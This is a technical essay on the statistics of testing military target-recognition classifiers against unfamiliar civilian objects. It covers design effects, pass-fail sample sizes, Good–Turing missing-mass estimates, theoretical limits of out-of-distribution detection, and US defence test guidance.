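All 250 images of one tractor show the same tracks, cab and exhaust pipe. If the classifier labels the first 50 "armoured carrier", it will probably label the next one the same way, so the testers learn little from it. Further images show how the result varies with angle, range and background, but not how the classifier would label another make of tractor, let alone a drilling truck.

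The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this kind of mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, uses his term for pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent.

Psychologists face the same problem with the pictures or words they show participants. A researcher who uses ten photographs of angry faces usually wants to draw conclusions about angry faces in general. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* points out that the items in such an experiment are only a random sample of those the researcher could have used. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* calls ignoring this in the analysis the "stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The remedy is to treat each item as a random effect, meaning a random draw from a larger population.

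For an open-set test, the items are the object types. Let y be 1 if image i of type t gets a hostile label and 0 if it doesn't. Then

y_ti = μ + u_t + e_ti

where μ is the average rate over all types, u_t is the difference between type t's own rate and that average, and e_ti is the variation among images of the same type. If the testers take n images of each of k types, the variance of the measured rate is

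σ_u²/k + σ_e²/(kn)

where σ_u² is the variance between types and σ_e² the variance within them. Extra images of the same types shrink only the part that comes from σ_e². To shrink the part from σ_u², testers have to add types. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an international standard for systems such as fingerprint readers, applies the same reasoning to people. Ten attempts by each of 100 people, it warns, do not give the same certainty as one attempt by each of 1,000.

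Testers who care only about the 40 types in the test don't need any of this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is greater for the wider population, so a difference between two systems may be statistically significant on the fixed set but not for the population. Unlike "no hostile labels on these 40 types", the claim "a low hostile-label rate on civilian objects in this district" is about a population, and its uncertainty depends mainly on the number of types tested.

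### The design effect

The within-type correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between types:

ρ = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²)

If every image of a type always gets the same result, ρ is 1. If all types have the same rate, ρ is 0. Written in terms of ρ, the variance of the measured rate is the variance for kn independent images multiplied by

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced this factor, the design effect, for samples that come in groups, such as several people from each household. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative. With 250 images of each type and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 249, or 125.5. The 10,000 images are therefore about as informative as 80 independent ones.

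The table shows this number for 40 types.

| Images per type | Total images | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 | Worth, if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 400 | 211 | 73 | 40 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 339 | 78 | 40 |
| 250 | 10,000 | 386 | 80 | 40 |

With 40 types of object and a correlation of 0.5 within each type, going from 10 to 250 images per type adds 9,600 images but only as much information as about seven independent images. More images of the same types can never raise the effective sample size above k/ρ, the number of types divided by the correlation, which is 80 here.

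A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for target recognition. Novak and colleagues' rejection rates of 25 per cent for the Humvee and 95 per cent for the M35 imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the method of estimation, although two types are far too few for a reliable figure. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found similar clustering in a reading test for language models, which had 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, which is the square root of the variance. That implies a correlation of about 0.5 if every passage had the same number of questions. In another reading test, with only three or four questions per passage, the same adjustment raised the standard error by a tenth. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions, which for an open-set test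 means the number of types beside the number of images.

The correction can widen the interval considerably. In the earlier example of 20 types with 50 images each, the hostile-label rate was 12 per cent, mostly because of the excavator and the drilling truck. If the 1,000 images were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from 10 to 14 per cent. But the correlation is about 0.82 and the design effect about 41, so the images carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. With that sample size, the same formula gives an interval from −1 to 25 per cent.

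A rate can't be negative, so the formula doesn't work here. It assumes the measured rate follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with so few types. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for corrected standard errors of this kind, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against bell-curve intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Ross (2001), in *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics*, warned that the usual intervals are inaccurate for the small samples and extreme results common in target recognition tests, and proposed Bayesian intervals instead.

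Testers with a limited budget have to choose between more types and more images of each. Torrione, Collins and Morton (2014), in *Experiment design for measuring the probability of detection in remote sensing*, studied this choice for detectors of buried threats, where passing over the same object again may cost less than burying another. They derived a formula for the relative value of the two. Survey statisticians use a similar rule. If adding a type costs C and taking one more image costs c, the most precise result for the money comes from

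n = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ] images per type.

Suppose it costs €1,000 to hire and move a machine and €10 to take an image of it. At a correlation of 0.5, the best number of images per type is 10. A budget of €110,000 then covers 100 types, and the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. With 250 images per type, the same budget covers only 31 types, and the 7,750 images are equivalent to about 62 independent ones.

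### The rule of three

When a classifier gives no hostile labels, the correlation can't be estimated from the images because every result is the same. Testers can avoid assuming a value for it by recording one result per type. Under a strict rule, a type fails if any of its images gets a hostile label.

Let p be the share of types in the population that would fail. If the testers draw n types at random, the chance that none of them fails is

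(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 per cent. Any larger share would produce a clean test even less often. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 40 types, this rule gives 7.5 per cent and the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40), gives 7.2 per cent. A type with no hostile labels adds nothing to the rate by image, so 7.2 per cent is also an upper limit on that rate, averaged over the types on the list.

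In ISO/IEC's example, 300 independent samples without an error support a claimed error rate of 1 per cent or less. ISO/IEC also warns that the rule overstates confidence when results vary for more than one reason, for example because a system fails more often on some people than on others. A tester who has 10,000 images of 40 types of object makes this mistake by entering the number of images into the rule instead of the number of types.

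Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, worked out the exact numbers for detectors of contraband and dangerous substances. The smallest test that can support a limit p with confidence CL is

n = ln(1 − CL) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For a limit of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, this is 298.07, so the test needs 299 types. The table gives the number for other limits.

| Share of types that fail is below | Types needed, with no failures |
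|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Gilliam and colleagues point out that very strict requirements lead to impossibly large tests, and suggest looking for another way to verify them. Few testers could find 2,995 types of civilian machine and shelter, or afford to record them.

Some rules of thumb set a lower minimum. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), a US Defense Department handbook on inspecting parts for flaws, calls for at least 100 independent opportunities for a false alarm when the required rate is below 1 per cent. A test of that size can reveal a rate well above 1 per cent, but it can't demonstrate that the rate is below 1 per cent. A classifier that fails on exactly 1 per cent of types has a 37 per cent chance of passing a test of 100 types without a failure, and a test with no failures supports an upper limit no lower than 3 per cent.

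A test that allows no failures also rejects many good classifiers. If the true share is 0.5 per cent, half of what the requirement allows, the classifier has only a 22 per cent chance of passing a test of 299 types. Even at 0.1 per cent, it fails about one time in four. Testers can make this less likely by using more types and allowing some failures. To support the same limit of 1 per cent, they need 473 types if they allow one failure and 628 if they allow two. They have to choose how many failures to allow before the test begins. If they start with 299 types and add more each time one fails, a bad classifier gets several chances to pass.

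### Weighting by how common each type is

The calculation so far treats all types equally, so a rare crane counts as much as the most common trailer. That suits a claim about types. A user who wants to know how often the classifier will err in a particular place needs to weight each type by how common it is there:

R = Σ w_t r_t

Here r_t is the hostile-label rate for type t, and w_t is that type's share of the unfamiliar civilian objects in the area, so the weights add up to 1. The table applies this to a farming district and a port, using invented numbers and only six types. A reach stacker is a heavy vehicle that lifts shipping containers with a long boom.

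| Type | Hostile-label rate | Share in farming district | Share in port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain trailer | 2% | 60% | 5% |
| Pallet shelter | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Combine harvester | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Mobile crane | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Reach stacker | 40% | 0% | 15% |
| Container trailer | 1% | 0% | 60% |
| Weighted rate | | 5.2% | 10.2% |

The classifier, threshold and images are the same in both columns, but the rate in the port is about twice as high. Most of that comes from the reach stackers, which contribute 6 of the 10.2 points. The plain average of the six types, 16.3 per cent, is wrong for both places. A buyer who sees only the farming figure would underestimate the errors in a port, so testers should publish the rate for each type and let users apply their own weights.

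Weighting usually makes the result less certain, because a few common types dominate it. If the true rate for grain trailers were 5 per cent instead of 2, the farming figure would rise from 5.2 to 7 per cent, while an error of the same size for cranes would add only 0.15 points. A common approximation, 1/Σw_t², gives the number of equally weighted types that would be as informative. For the farming district this is about 2.2, although four types in the table occur there.

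Testers can avoid calculating weights by drawing individual objects at random from the area, because common types will then appear in the sample about as often as they do on the ground. The unit for the area's rate is then the object, not its type. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and others for the principle that the need to allow for groups depends on how researchers drew the sample, not just on whether results within a group are correlated. If the classifier gives no hostile label to 299 objects drawn independently, with one image of each, the testers can claim a rate below 1 per cent for that area at that time. The claim holds even if ten of the objects are the same model of trailer.

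But those 299 objects might belong to only 30 types. The testers couldn't then claim that fewer than 1 per cent of types fail, and the result would not apply to a port, where other types are common. They also have to draw the objects one by one. If they choose map squares at random and record everything in each, they have to count squares rather than objects, because one square may contain five identical trailers owned by the same farmer.

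### Random samples and hand-picked hard cases

A measured rate describes a population only if the testers randomly selected the members they examined. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* applies this to the people who operate the equipment. If three inspectors are to represent everyone who might do the job, the testers should choose them at random. An evaluator who picks objects because they resemble targets has not sampled at random, so the resulting error rate describes only the objects tested.

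Suppose an evaluator picks 20 hard cases, including a tracked excavator and a drilling truck with its mast folded, and the classifier labels eight of them hostile. Like a computer search for failures, this gives the developer failures to fix, but it doesn't give an error rate, because a more inventive evaluator might have found 20 cases that all fail. Combining the hard cases with a random sample makes things worse. If a random sample of 40 types produced no failures, the pooled result would be 8 out of 60, or 13 per cent, which doesn't describe either group.

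A third kind of sample is chosen for convenience rather than at random or for difficulty. Testers may use whatever machines a nearby dealer will lend them, which will probably be new, clean and common. ISO/IEC warns of the same bias in biometric tests that rely on volunteers, where people with disabilities may be under-represented. It also notes that once a sample is large enough, the way it was selected causes more error than its limited size. Borrowing another hundred machines from the same dealer would then make the limit look tighter without making it more trustworthy.

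It seems best to report random samples and hard cases in separate tables. For the random sample, testers can give the list they drew from, the number of types and images, the number of failures, the threshold and the upper limit. For the hard cases, they can list each object, why they chose it and the labels it received, but leave out the percentage. For example, the first table might show that none of 40 random types failed, which puts the upper limit at 7.2 per cent, and the second might show that the classifier labelled a drilling truck with a folded mast as a missile launcher.

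These two findings are compatible, because the random draw may have missed drilling trucks. If a survey shows that they make up 2 per cent of the unfamiliar civilian objects in an area, and the classifier labels every drilling truck hostile, the error rate there is at least 2 per cent, whatever the random sample showed.

Testers who know how common the hard types are can go further and combine the two kinds of evidence properly. Before the test, they divide the objects on their list into a hard group and a remainder. They test every type in the hard group and draw objects at random from the remainder. Suppose the hard group makes up 3 per cent of the objects in the area and has a weighted hostile-label rate of 40 per cent, while 299 random objects from the remainder produce no hostile labels. The upper limit for the whole area is then about

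0.03 × 40% + 0.97 × 1% = 2.2%.

This treats the rate for the hard group as exact, so the testers need enough images of each hard type to measure it well. They also have to include every type that meets their definition of hard, not only those they expect the system to fail on.

### How many types have published tests used?

Published tests on military vehicles have used far fewer unfamiliar types than these calculations require. The table shows the lowest upper limit on the error rate that each number of types could support if the researchers had drawn the types at random and none had failed.

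| Unfamiliar types | Tests with this number | 95% upper limit with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Novak and colleagues; the pickup and SUV in the tests by Cuellar and colleagues | 78% |
| 3 | Safaei and colleagues; Inkawhich; Xiao and colleagues | 63% |
| 4 | Cuellar and colleagues, mixed division | 53% |
| 6 | Cuellar and colleagues, tracked types known | 39% |

A classifier that made no errors on the pickup and the SUV could therefore still give hostile labels to three-quarters of civilian vehicle types. Repeating the test with other types held out helps only a little. Inkawhich's 250 runs drew on ten types of vehicle, and even if none of the ten produced a failure, the upper limit on the error rate would be 26 per cent. Each run also trained a new classifier, so that limit would apply to the training method rather than to any one classifier.

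The researchers wanted to compare rejection methods, and a handful of types may be enough to show that one method does better than another on those types. The results become misleading when readers take them as error rates for unfamiliar objects in general. Kerekes (2008) similarly criticized target detection studies for often presenting detection rates from small samples as precise values without error bars.

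The 40 types of civilian vehicle in *ATRNet-STAR* would allow a larger test, although at a correlation of 0.5 the roughly 2,400 public images per type would together be equivalent to only about 80 independent images. If a classifier trained on other vehicles gave none of the 40 types a hostile label, the limit would be 7.2 per cent. That limit would apply only to a population from which the 40 types were a random sample, so it would not cover shelters or other structures, which are not among them.

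## Can a finite test speak for an unlimited range of civilian objects?

A finite test can support an error rate for objects like those in the area the testers surveyed, including types the survey happened to miss, but not for everything a classifier might ever encounter. A sampling frame can list only what exists when testers compile it, so it leaves out next year's combine harvesters, shelters that displaced families will build from doors and tarpaulin, and lorries that shellfire will strip to the chassis.

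A larger sample from the same frame doesn't show how a classifier will treat objects outside that frame. If testers showed a classifier every civilian object in a district and it labelled none of them hostile, the result would have no sampling error for that day, but the classifier could still label a shelter built the next morning as hostile. Bapst and colleagues describe target recognition as working in "a world with an infinite number of possible input images". An average over such a range has no meaning until someone states how likely each object is. Testers can get those likelihoods from a particular place and period, but not from "all civilian objects", because the law defines civilian objects only as those that are not military objectives.

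### Estimating the share of unseen types

The missing mass is the probability that the next object met is of a type not yet seen in the survey. It may seem impossible to estimate, since the survey contains no examples of such types. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a survey has n sightings and F₁ types appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

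missing mass ≈ F₁ / n.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, point out that this amounts to leaving out one sighting at a time. Each trial removes one sighting from the survey and treats it as the next object. Its type is new only if no remaining sighting shares it, which means it was one of the F₁ types seen once. One trial per sighting gives F₁ new types in n trials. Each trial uses a survey one sighting short, but with thousands of sightings the difference is negligible.

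Suppose testers record 2,000 sightings of unfamiliar civilian objects in the area of use, and 60 types appear once. The estimated missing mass is 60/2,000, so about 3 per cent of future sightings will be of unseen types. The testers also find a hostile-label rate of 1 per cent on the types they have seen, weighted by how common each type is. The overall rate is

R = (1 − M) × r_seen + M × r_new

where M is the missing mass, and r_seen and r_new are the hostile-label rates on seen and unseen types. If the classifier rejects every unseen type, R is 0.97 per cent. If it labels all of them hostile, R is 3.97 per cent. The overall rate therefore lies between about 1 and 4 per cent.

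Testers can narrow this range by measuring errors on the types seen once, because leaving out the single sighting of such a type would make it unseen. If they ran the classifier on all 60 of these objects and it labelled six as hostile, r_new is probably near 10 per cent and the overall rate near 1.3 per cent. These estimates hold only if the developer has not tuned the classifier on those objects and if future unseen types resemble the rare types in the survey. The wider range of 1 to 4 per cent requires no assumption about how the classifier treats unseen types.

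### The error of the estimate

Zhang and Zhang (2009), in *Asymptotic normality of a nonparametric estimator of sample coverage*, worked out when a standard interval for the missing mass is valid. At 95 per cent confidence, the interval is

F₁/n ± 1.96 × √[F₁(1 − F₁/n) + 2F₂] / n

where F₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If the survey has 25 such types, the interval runs from about 2 to 4 per cent, and the top of the range for the overall rate rises from 4 to 5 per cent. The formula needs a good number of types seen once or twice. If every type appeared at least three times, it would give a missing mass of zero with no uncertainty at all, which is too optimistic.

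Testers can put an upper limit on the missing mass without assuming how common each type is, but the limit is loose. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the Good–Turing estimate to explain why language models invent facts, and it states a bound that holds for any population. With n sightings, the chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more is at most exp(−nε²). For 2,000 sightings and a 5 per cent chance, ε is 3.9 percentage points, which is more than the estimated missing mass. The bound also does not cover the error in estimating that average.

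Very small values of the missing mass are even harder to estimate. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no formula can estimate the missing mass to within a small fixed proportion for every population, however large the survey. They constructed pairs of populations that can produce identical surveys even though one has 1.4 times the missing mass of the other. An error of that size hardly matters to a user who wants to know whether the missing mass is nearer 3 or 30 per cent, but it matters more to one who needs to show that it is below one in ten thousand.

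The Good–Turing estimate achieves this proportional accuracy in populations with a "heavy tail", where a few types are common and many are rare. Civilian objects probably follow this pattern, since a farming district has many trailers and a few each of many unusual machines. But a heavy tail makes the missing mass fall slowly. In one of Zhang and Zhang's examples, a type's share is roughly proportional to 1/rank^b, and the number of types seen exactly once after n sightings grows as n^(1/b). If b is 2, the missing mass shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sightings. Halving it from 3 to 1.5 per cent would take 8,000 sightings, and reducing it to 0.3 per cent would take 200,000.

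Zhang and Zhang also give a real example, a sample of 2,568 gene fragments from tomato flowers. In it, 1,434 genes appeared only once, so the next fragment had about a 56 per cent chance of coming from a gene not already in the sample.

### What counts as a type?

The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide objects into types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh studied this in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), using 1,533 short recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity, such as walking, gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five recordings.

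Pal and colleagues found almost the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and took this as a sign that the problem is general. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because any small collection will look thinly covered if researchers sort it finely enough. But how the categories are defined does affect the figure, and this applies equally to vehicles.

The testers in the example might have 60 types seen once if they treat all combine harvesters as one type, but 300 if they count each make and model separately, which would raise the missing mass to 15 per cent. The broad definition gives a smaller missing mass, but the 1 per cent rate on "seen" types is then applied to models nobody tested. With the narrow definition, that rate is more trustworthy but applies to fewer objects. Testers should therefore choose the definition before counting and use it for both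 parts of the calculation.

Damaged and improvised objects don't fit neatly into types, because no two are quite alike. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to such cases by replacing types with distances. The missing mass becomes the chance that the next observation lies further than a chosen distance from every earlier one. The estimate is the share of observations with no other observation within that distance.

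Testers could apply this to images of shelters, but they would need a suitable measure of distance between them. The classifier's own features are a poor basis for that measure, because an object whose unusual parts activate none of them will seem close to the others, making the estimated missing mass too low.

### How war changes the population

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the sightings are independent random draws from one population, and that future objects will come from it too. It allows for existing types that were missed, but not for types that arrive later. In a war, residents may leave with furniture stacked on farm trailers, aid agencies may bring in water tanks and tents, and drivers may weld steel plates over their cabs. Shelling gives familiar vehicles and buildings new shapes. People also respond to attacks. For example, farmers who hide their tractors under nets make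 them look more like military vehicles.

Suppose kinds of object absent from the original population come to make up 10 per cent of the unfamiliar civilian objects in the area. The classifier might reject all of them or label all of them hostile, so the overall rate of hostile labels lies between 0.9 and 13.6 per cent. More sightings from before the war would not narrow this range much, because most of its width comes from objects that did not exist then.

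Sightings also come in groups. If an aid agency puts up 50 identical tents and a drone records them all, the survey gains 50 sightings but no types seen only once. The estimated missing mass therefore falls, even though the testers have learned about only one new type. They can count each camp as a single sighting, but the estimate then applies to the next place the drone visits rather than the next object it records.

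### Why no method can guarantee rejection

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method trained only on known objects cannot be guaranteed to approach the lowest achievable error as its training set grows, unless there are limits on what unfamiliar objects can look like. "Out-of-distribution" data here come from classes that were absent from training. The result applies to developers who hope to avoid the sampling problem with a method that rejects everything unfamiliar.

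The same training images are compatible with many possibilities for what a new image shows. An image that falls in a gap between two training images of a tank could show a tank from an angle that nobody photographed, or it could show an excavator. The training set is the same in both cases, so the method gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. More training images make the gaps smaller, but some always remain.

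The problem is worse if a known and an unfamiliar object can produce the same image, as a gun barrel and a grain pipe might at 5 kilometres. Fang and colleagues show that learning is possible only if

lowest R = (1 − α) × lowest R_known + α × lowest R_unfamiliar

where α is the share of unfamiliar objects, R is the error on the mixture, and the other two terms are the errors on each group. The right-hand side allows a different rule for each group. Accepting every image avoids all rejections of known objects, and rejecting every image avoids all errors on unfamiliar ones. On the left, a single rule has to handle both groups, and it must make some errors on the images they share. The best compromise depends on how common unfamiliar objects are, which the training images don't reveal.

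Ruling out shared images is not enough to restore the guarantee. Fang and colleagues proved that learning can still fail for classifiers of limited complexity, including ordinary neural networks, if the range of possible images is infinite. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar limits for AUROC, so the problem does not come from choosing a threshold. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that learning is still impossible in general even if complexity is unlimited and the necessary number of training images can vary from case to case.

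Several added assumptions do restore a guarantee, but they fit civilian objects poorly.

| Added assumption | What it guarantees | Does it hold for civilian objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Every unfamiliar object is at least a fixed distance from every known one | Learning is possible | Perhaps for greenhouses, but probably not for tracked excavators at long range |
| No shared images, and the probability of known or of unfamiliar images changes smoothly from one image to similar ones | Learning is possible | Shared images are likely at long range, and smoothness is hard to check |
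| No shared images, any blend of two known images is also a possible known image, and the known images have a continuous probability density | Learning is possible, but nobody can state the necessary number of training images in advance | Not for raw images: a blend of a tank's front and side views is not a view of a tank |
| No shared images, and only a finite number of possible images | Learning is possible with a large enough network | True of digital images, but the number is too large to help |

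The guarantee in the last row has little practical value. It depends on the number of possible images being finite, but a thermal image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10^2466 possible versions.

The most promising assumption is that unfamiliar objects lie at least a fixed distance from the known classes. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour method can succeed under this assumption if the range of images is bounded and a classifier can learn the known classes. But the developer has to know the distance beforehand, and a finite sample of civilian objects can't establish it because the next object may be closer. Fang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether any method can reliably reject objects that closely resemble known classes.

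These theorems don't imply that a particular classifier will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work reasonably well because real data have favourable properties, or because the cases that arise are average rather than worst-case. A classifier might reject every harvester in a county, but nobody can infer this from the rejection method alone, so testers still have to test it on the harvesters.

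### Unforeseeable failures and the case for testing

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that autonomous military systems are liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Such systems need data that match those used in development and testing, but wartime conditions often prevent them from collecting such data. In a statement that UNIDIR (2021) published with the report, Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail, but that the failure modes of autonomous ones are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

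Holland Michel's argument is persuasive about individual failures. Before a drilling truck appears, testers may have no reason to suspect that the classifier will classify it as a missile launcher. But they can sometimes estimate how often failures will occur without knowing what they will be. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next object will be of a type not yet seen, much as an insurer can predict the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. The argument is stronger when war changes the mix of objects after the survey, because testers then can't foresee the failures or their frequency.

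Wood (2023), an ethicist at Ghent University, argues for testing in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*. He was responding not to Holland Michel but to press reports of a simulated drone that killed its operator, a simulation that the US Air Force said never took place. Wood argues that developers test weapons to find dangerous behaviour, and that finding it is a reason to fix the system rather than abandon it. He also warns that punishing developers for every failure gives them a reason to hide failures. In an open-set test, a developer under that pressure might choose civilian objects that the system is unlikely to mistake for targets, such as haystacks, over ones it could more easily confuse with them, such as excavators.

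One of Wood's examples supports both sides. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications as they crossed the international date line over the Pacific. The aircraft got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. Testing had missed the problem, but once it appeared, a single repair could remove it from the whole fleet. Errors on civilian objects are less likely to be fixed by a single repair, because training a classifier to recognize one type of machine may not help it recognize the next.

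Wood accepts that testing is never really complete, especially as adversaries look for ways to undermine weapons. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether evidence accumulates fast enough. Self-driving car engineers have the same problem. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes a safety standard, SOTIF, that divides driving scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Developers are supposed to reduce the unknown hazardous group until the chance of meeting one of its scenarios is "sufficiently small". The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

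*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) suggests that developers may not always be able to reach that point before deployment. If the events that cause failures have a heavy tail, finding enough of them may be too expensive, even when the car handles every known hazard well. The same could be true of target recognition. In the heavy-tailed example above, cutting the missing mass to 0.3 per cent took 200,000 sightings, and people would have to identify the type of object in each one.

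### Restricting place, time and target types

A military can limit where, when and against what it uses a classifier, instead of trying to test it against every kind of object. Wood notes that US policy already requires temporal, geographic and operational constraints on autonomous weapons to reduce the chance of mistakes. Each kind of limit changes a different part of the estimate.

To include objects that arrive after the survey, let δ be their share of the unfamiliar civilian objects in the area. The highest possible rate is then

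R_max = (1 − δ) × [(1 − M) × r_seen + M] + δ

and the lowest is (1 − δ)(1 − M) × r_seen. The table applies these formulas to invented numbers.

| | Missing mass M | Later arrivals δ | Rate on seen types | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3% | 10% | 1% | 0.9–13.6% |
| Smaller area with fewer kinds of object | 0.5% | 10% | 1% | 0.9–11.3% |
| Use soon after the survey | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.0–4.9% |
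| Fewer hostile labels | 3% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.3–13.0% |
| All three restrictions | 0.5% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.4–1.9% |

Restricting the area can reduce the missing mass, because open farmland has fewer kinds of object than a district with a port. Testers need a separate survey of the smaller area to show this reduction. The restriction may also reduce the number of errors without changing the error rate, because the system encounters fewer civilian objects.

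A time limit reduces the share of later arrivals but doesn't change the missing mass of the original survey. In the table, it lowers the maximum rate more than either of the other measures, because later arrivals account for most of that maximum. How quickly they build up depends on the war, so a survey may stay useful for months in a quiet district but only for days once people start to flee.

Restricting target types lowers the hostile-label rate. If the system treats every "missile launcher" label as a rejection, drilling trucks that would have received that label no longer count as errors. Retraining the classifier without the launcher class may not have the same effect, because the new version may label the truck an armoured carrier. The maximum rate in the table still hardly changes, because nobody has shown that the system won't give the remaining hostile labels to the unseen types.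 Testers can get some evidence on this from the types seen once.

These restrictions work only if users follow them and the area doesn't change too much. A commander may want to use the system beyond the surveyed district, or refugees may move into it. The share of later arrivals is also the hardest number in the table to obtain before use, because no earlier survey contains it.

### Monitoring for new types after fielding

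In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review how developers can use detection of unfamiliar inputs throughout a system's life. They stress that safety claims hold only within the "operational design domain", the conditions for which developers designed the system. Unfamiliar inputs can still occur inside that domain. In their example, a car designed to read European traffic signs may not have learned a rare European sign, even though that sign, unlike a Chinese one, falls within its domain. Similarly, a target classifier restricted to farmland may avoid harbour cranes but still encounter an unfamiliar drilling truck.

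Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the design assumptions still hold and having a plan for responding to alerts. The plan should specify what to do immediately, how to assess the effect of the problem, and how to correct it. For a target classifier, the immediate step might be to stop it from labelling objects as hostile in a district where many new kinds of shelter have appeared, until testers have surveyed the district again.

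Automatic monitors are well suited to detecting what Hodge and colleagues call covariate shift, where the images change but the right label for any given image does not. For example, a camera system trained on daytime images might be used at night, a loose mounting might blur the images, or there might be more fog than the designers expected. Such changes affect many images at once, so a monitor can find them by measuring overall brightness or sharpness.

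A new civilian object that resembles a target is harder to catch, because the monitor usually relies on the same kinds of scores as the classifier's own rejection method. Analysts therefore also need to take a random sample of all the objects the system records, including those it labels with confidence, and identify them by other means, such as closer photographs or reports from people on the ground.

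A sample of objects encountered in use measures the share of new types directly. Suppose analysts identify 500 unfamiliar civilian objects during the first month of use. Based on the original survey, they would expect about 3 per cent of these, or 15 objects, to be of types the survey missed. If they find 40, or 8 per cent, that is far more than chance would explain. About 5 per cent of the objects are then probably of types that appeared after the survey, which widens the possible overall rate from 1–4 per cent to roughly 1–9 per cent.

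Identifying objects reliably is much harder in war than on a public road. A vehicle may have left before anyone can check it, or the area may be too dangerous to visit. The checks can also be biased. If a force quickly destroys many of the objects the classifier labels hostile, analysts will find the others easier to identify, and the measured hostile-label rate will be too low. To avoid this, analysts have to choose the sample before they know the labels and record the objects they could not identify instead of replacing them with easier ones.

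Monitoring in the field also finds some errors only after they have occurred. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* treats both this monitoring and improvement during development as essential. When a developer retrains a classifier on newly found objects, the testers also have to measure the hostile-label rate again on the types they have already tested.

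## What do official test rules ask for?

When US military testers evaluate an AI system for operational use, they must include some data unlike the training data. The rule does not set a maximum error rate. It also does not mention civilian objects, so testers could probably follow it without testing a classifier on objects such as combine harvesters.

Some official documents bind testers and others only advise them. The Defense Department's instructions and manuals set out what it requires, while its guidebooks describe how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a department information centre. The department's directives are also binding.

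### Advice on testing autonomous systems

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests done mainly during a system's development and is explicitly "not a directive". It applies to military systems that act physically and independently, and excludes decision aids that do not act physically. Its advice is therefore relevant to a classifier that selects targets for an attack drone, but not to one that only marks objects on an analyst's screen, as Maven's early software did.

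The guidebook lists factors that can affect a system's performance. It puts vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife and bystanders under background and clutter, and structures under terrain. These factors, together with weather, enemy actions and others, could produce billions to trillions of combinations.

A tester can cover a huge number of these combinations with very few types of object. Suppose a simulator contains models of five civilian vehicles and varies the light, weather, terrain, distance and viewing angle. It could produce a trillion different scenes, a scale the guidebook does describe, but the tester would still have tried only five types. Even if the tester chose the five at random and none failed, up to 45 per cent of types could still receive a hostile label. The guidebook warns that coverage is harder to achieve when testers define their input variables too broadly or too narrowly,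 and "vehicles" is too broad for an open-set test.

The advice on testing AI models is closer to what an open-set test needs. Testers should keep the test data independent of the training data, document the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment, and include "unexpected inputs, sensor failures, and adversarial attacks". A harvester absent from training could count as an unexpected input. So could a frame of pure noise, but Inkawhich's classifiers rejected noise far more easily than held-out vehicles.

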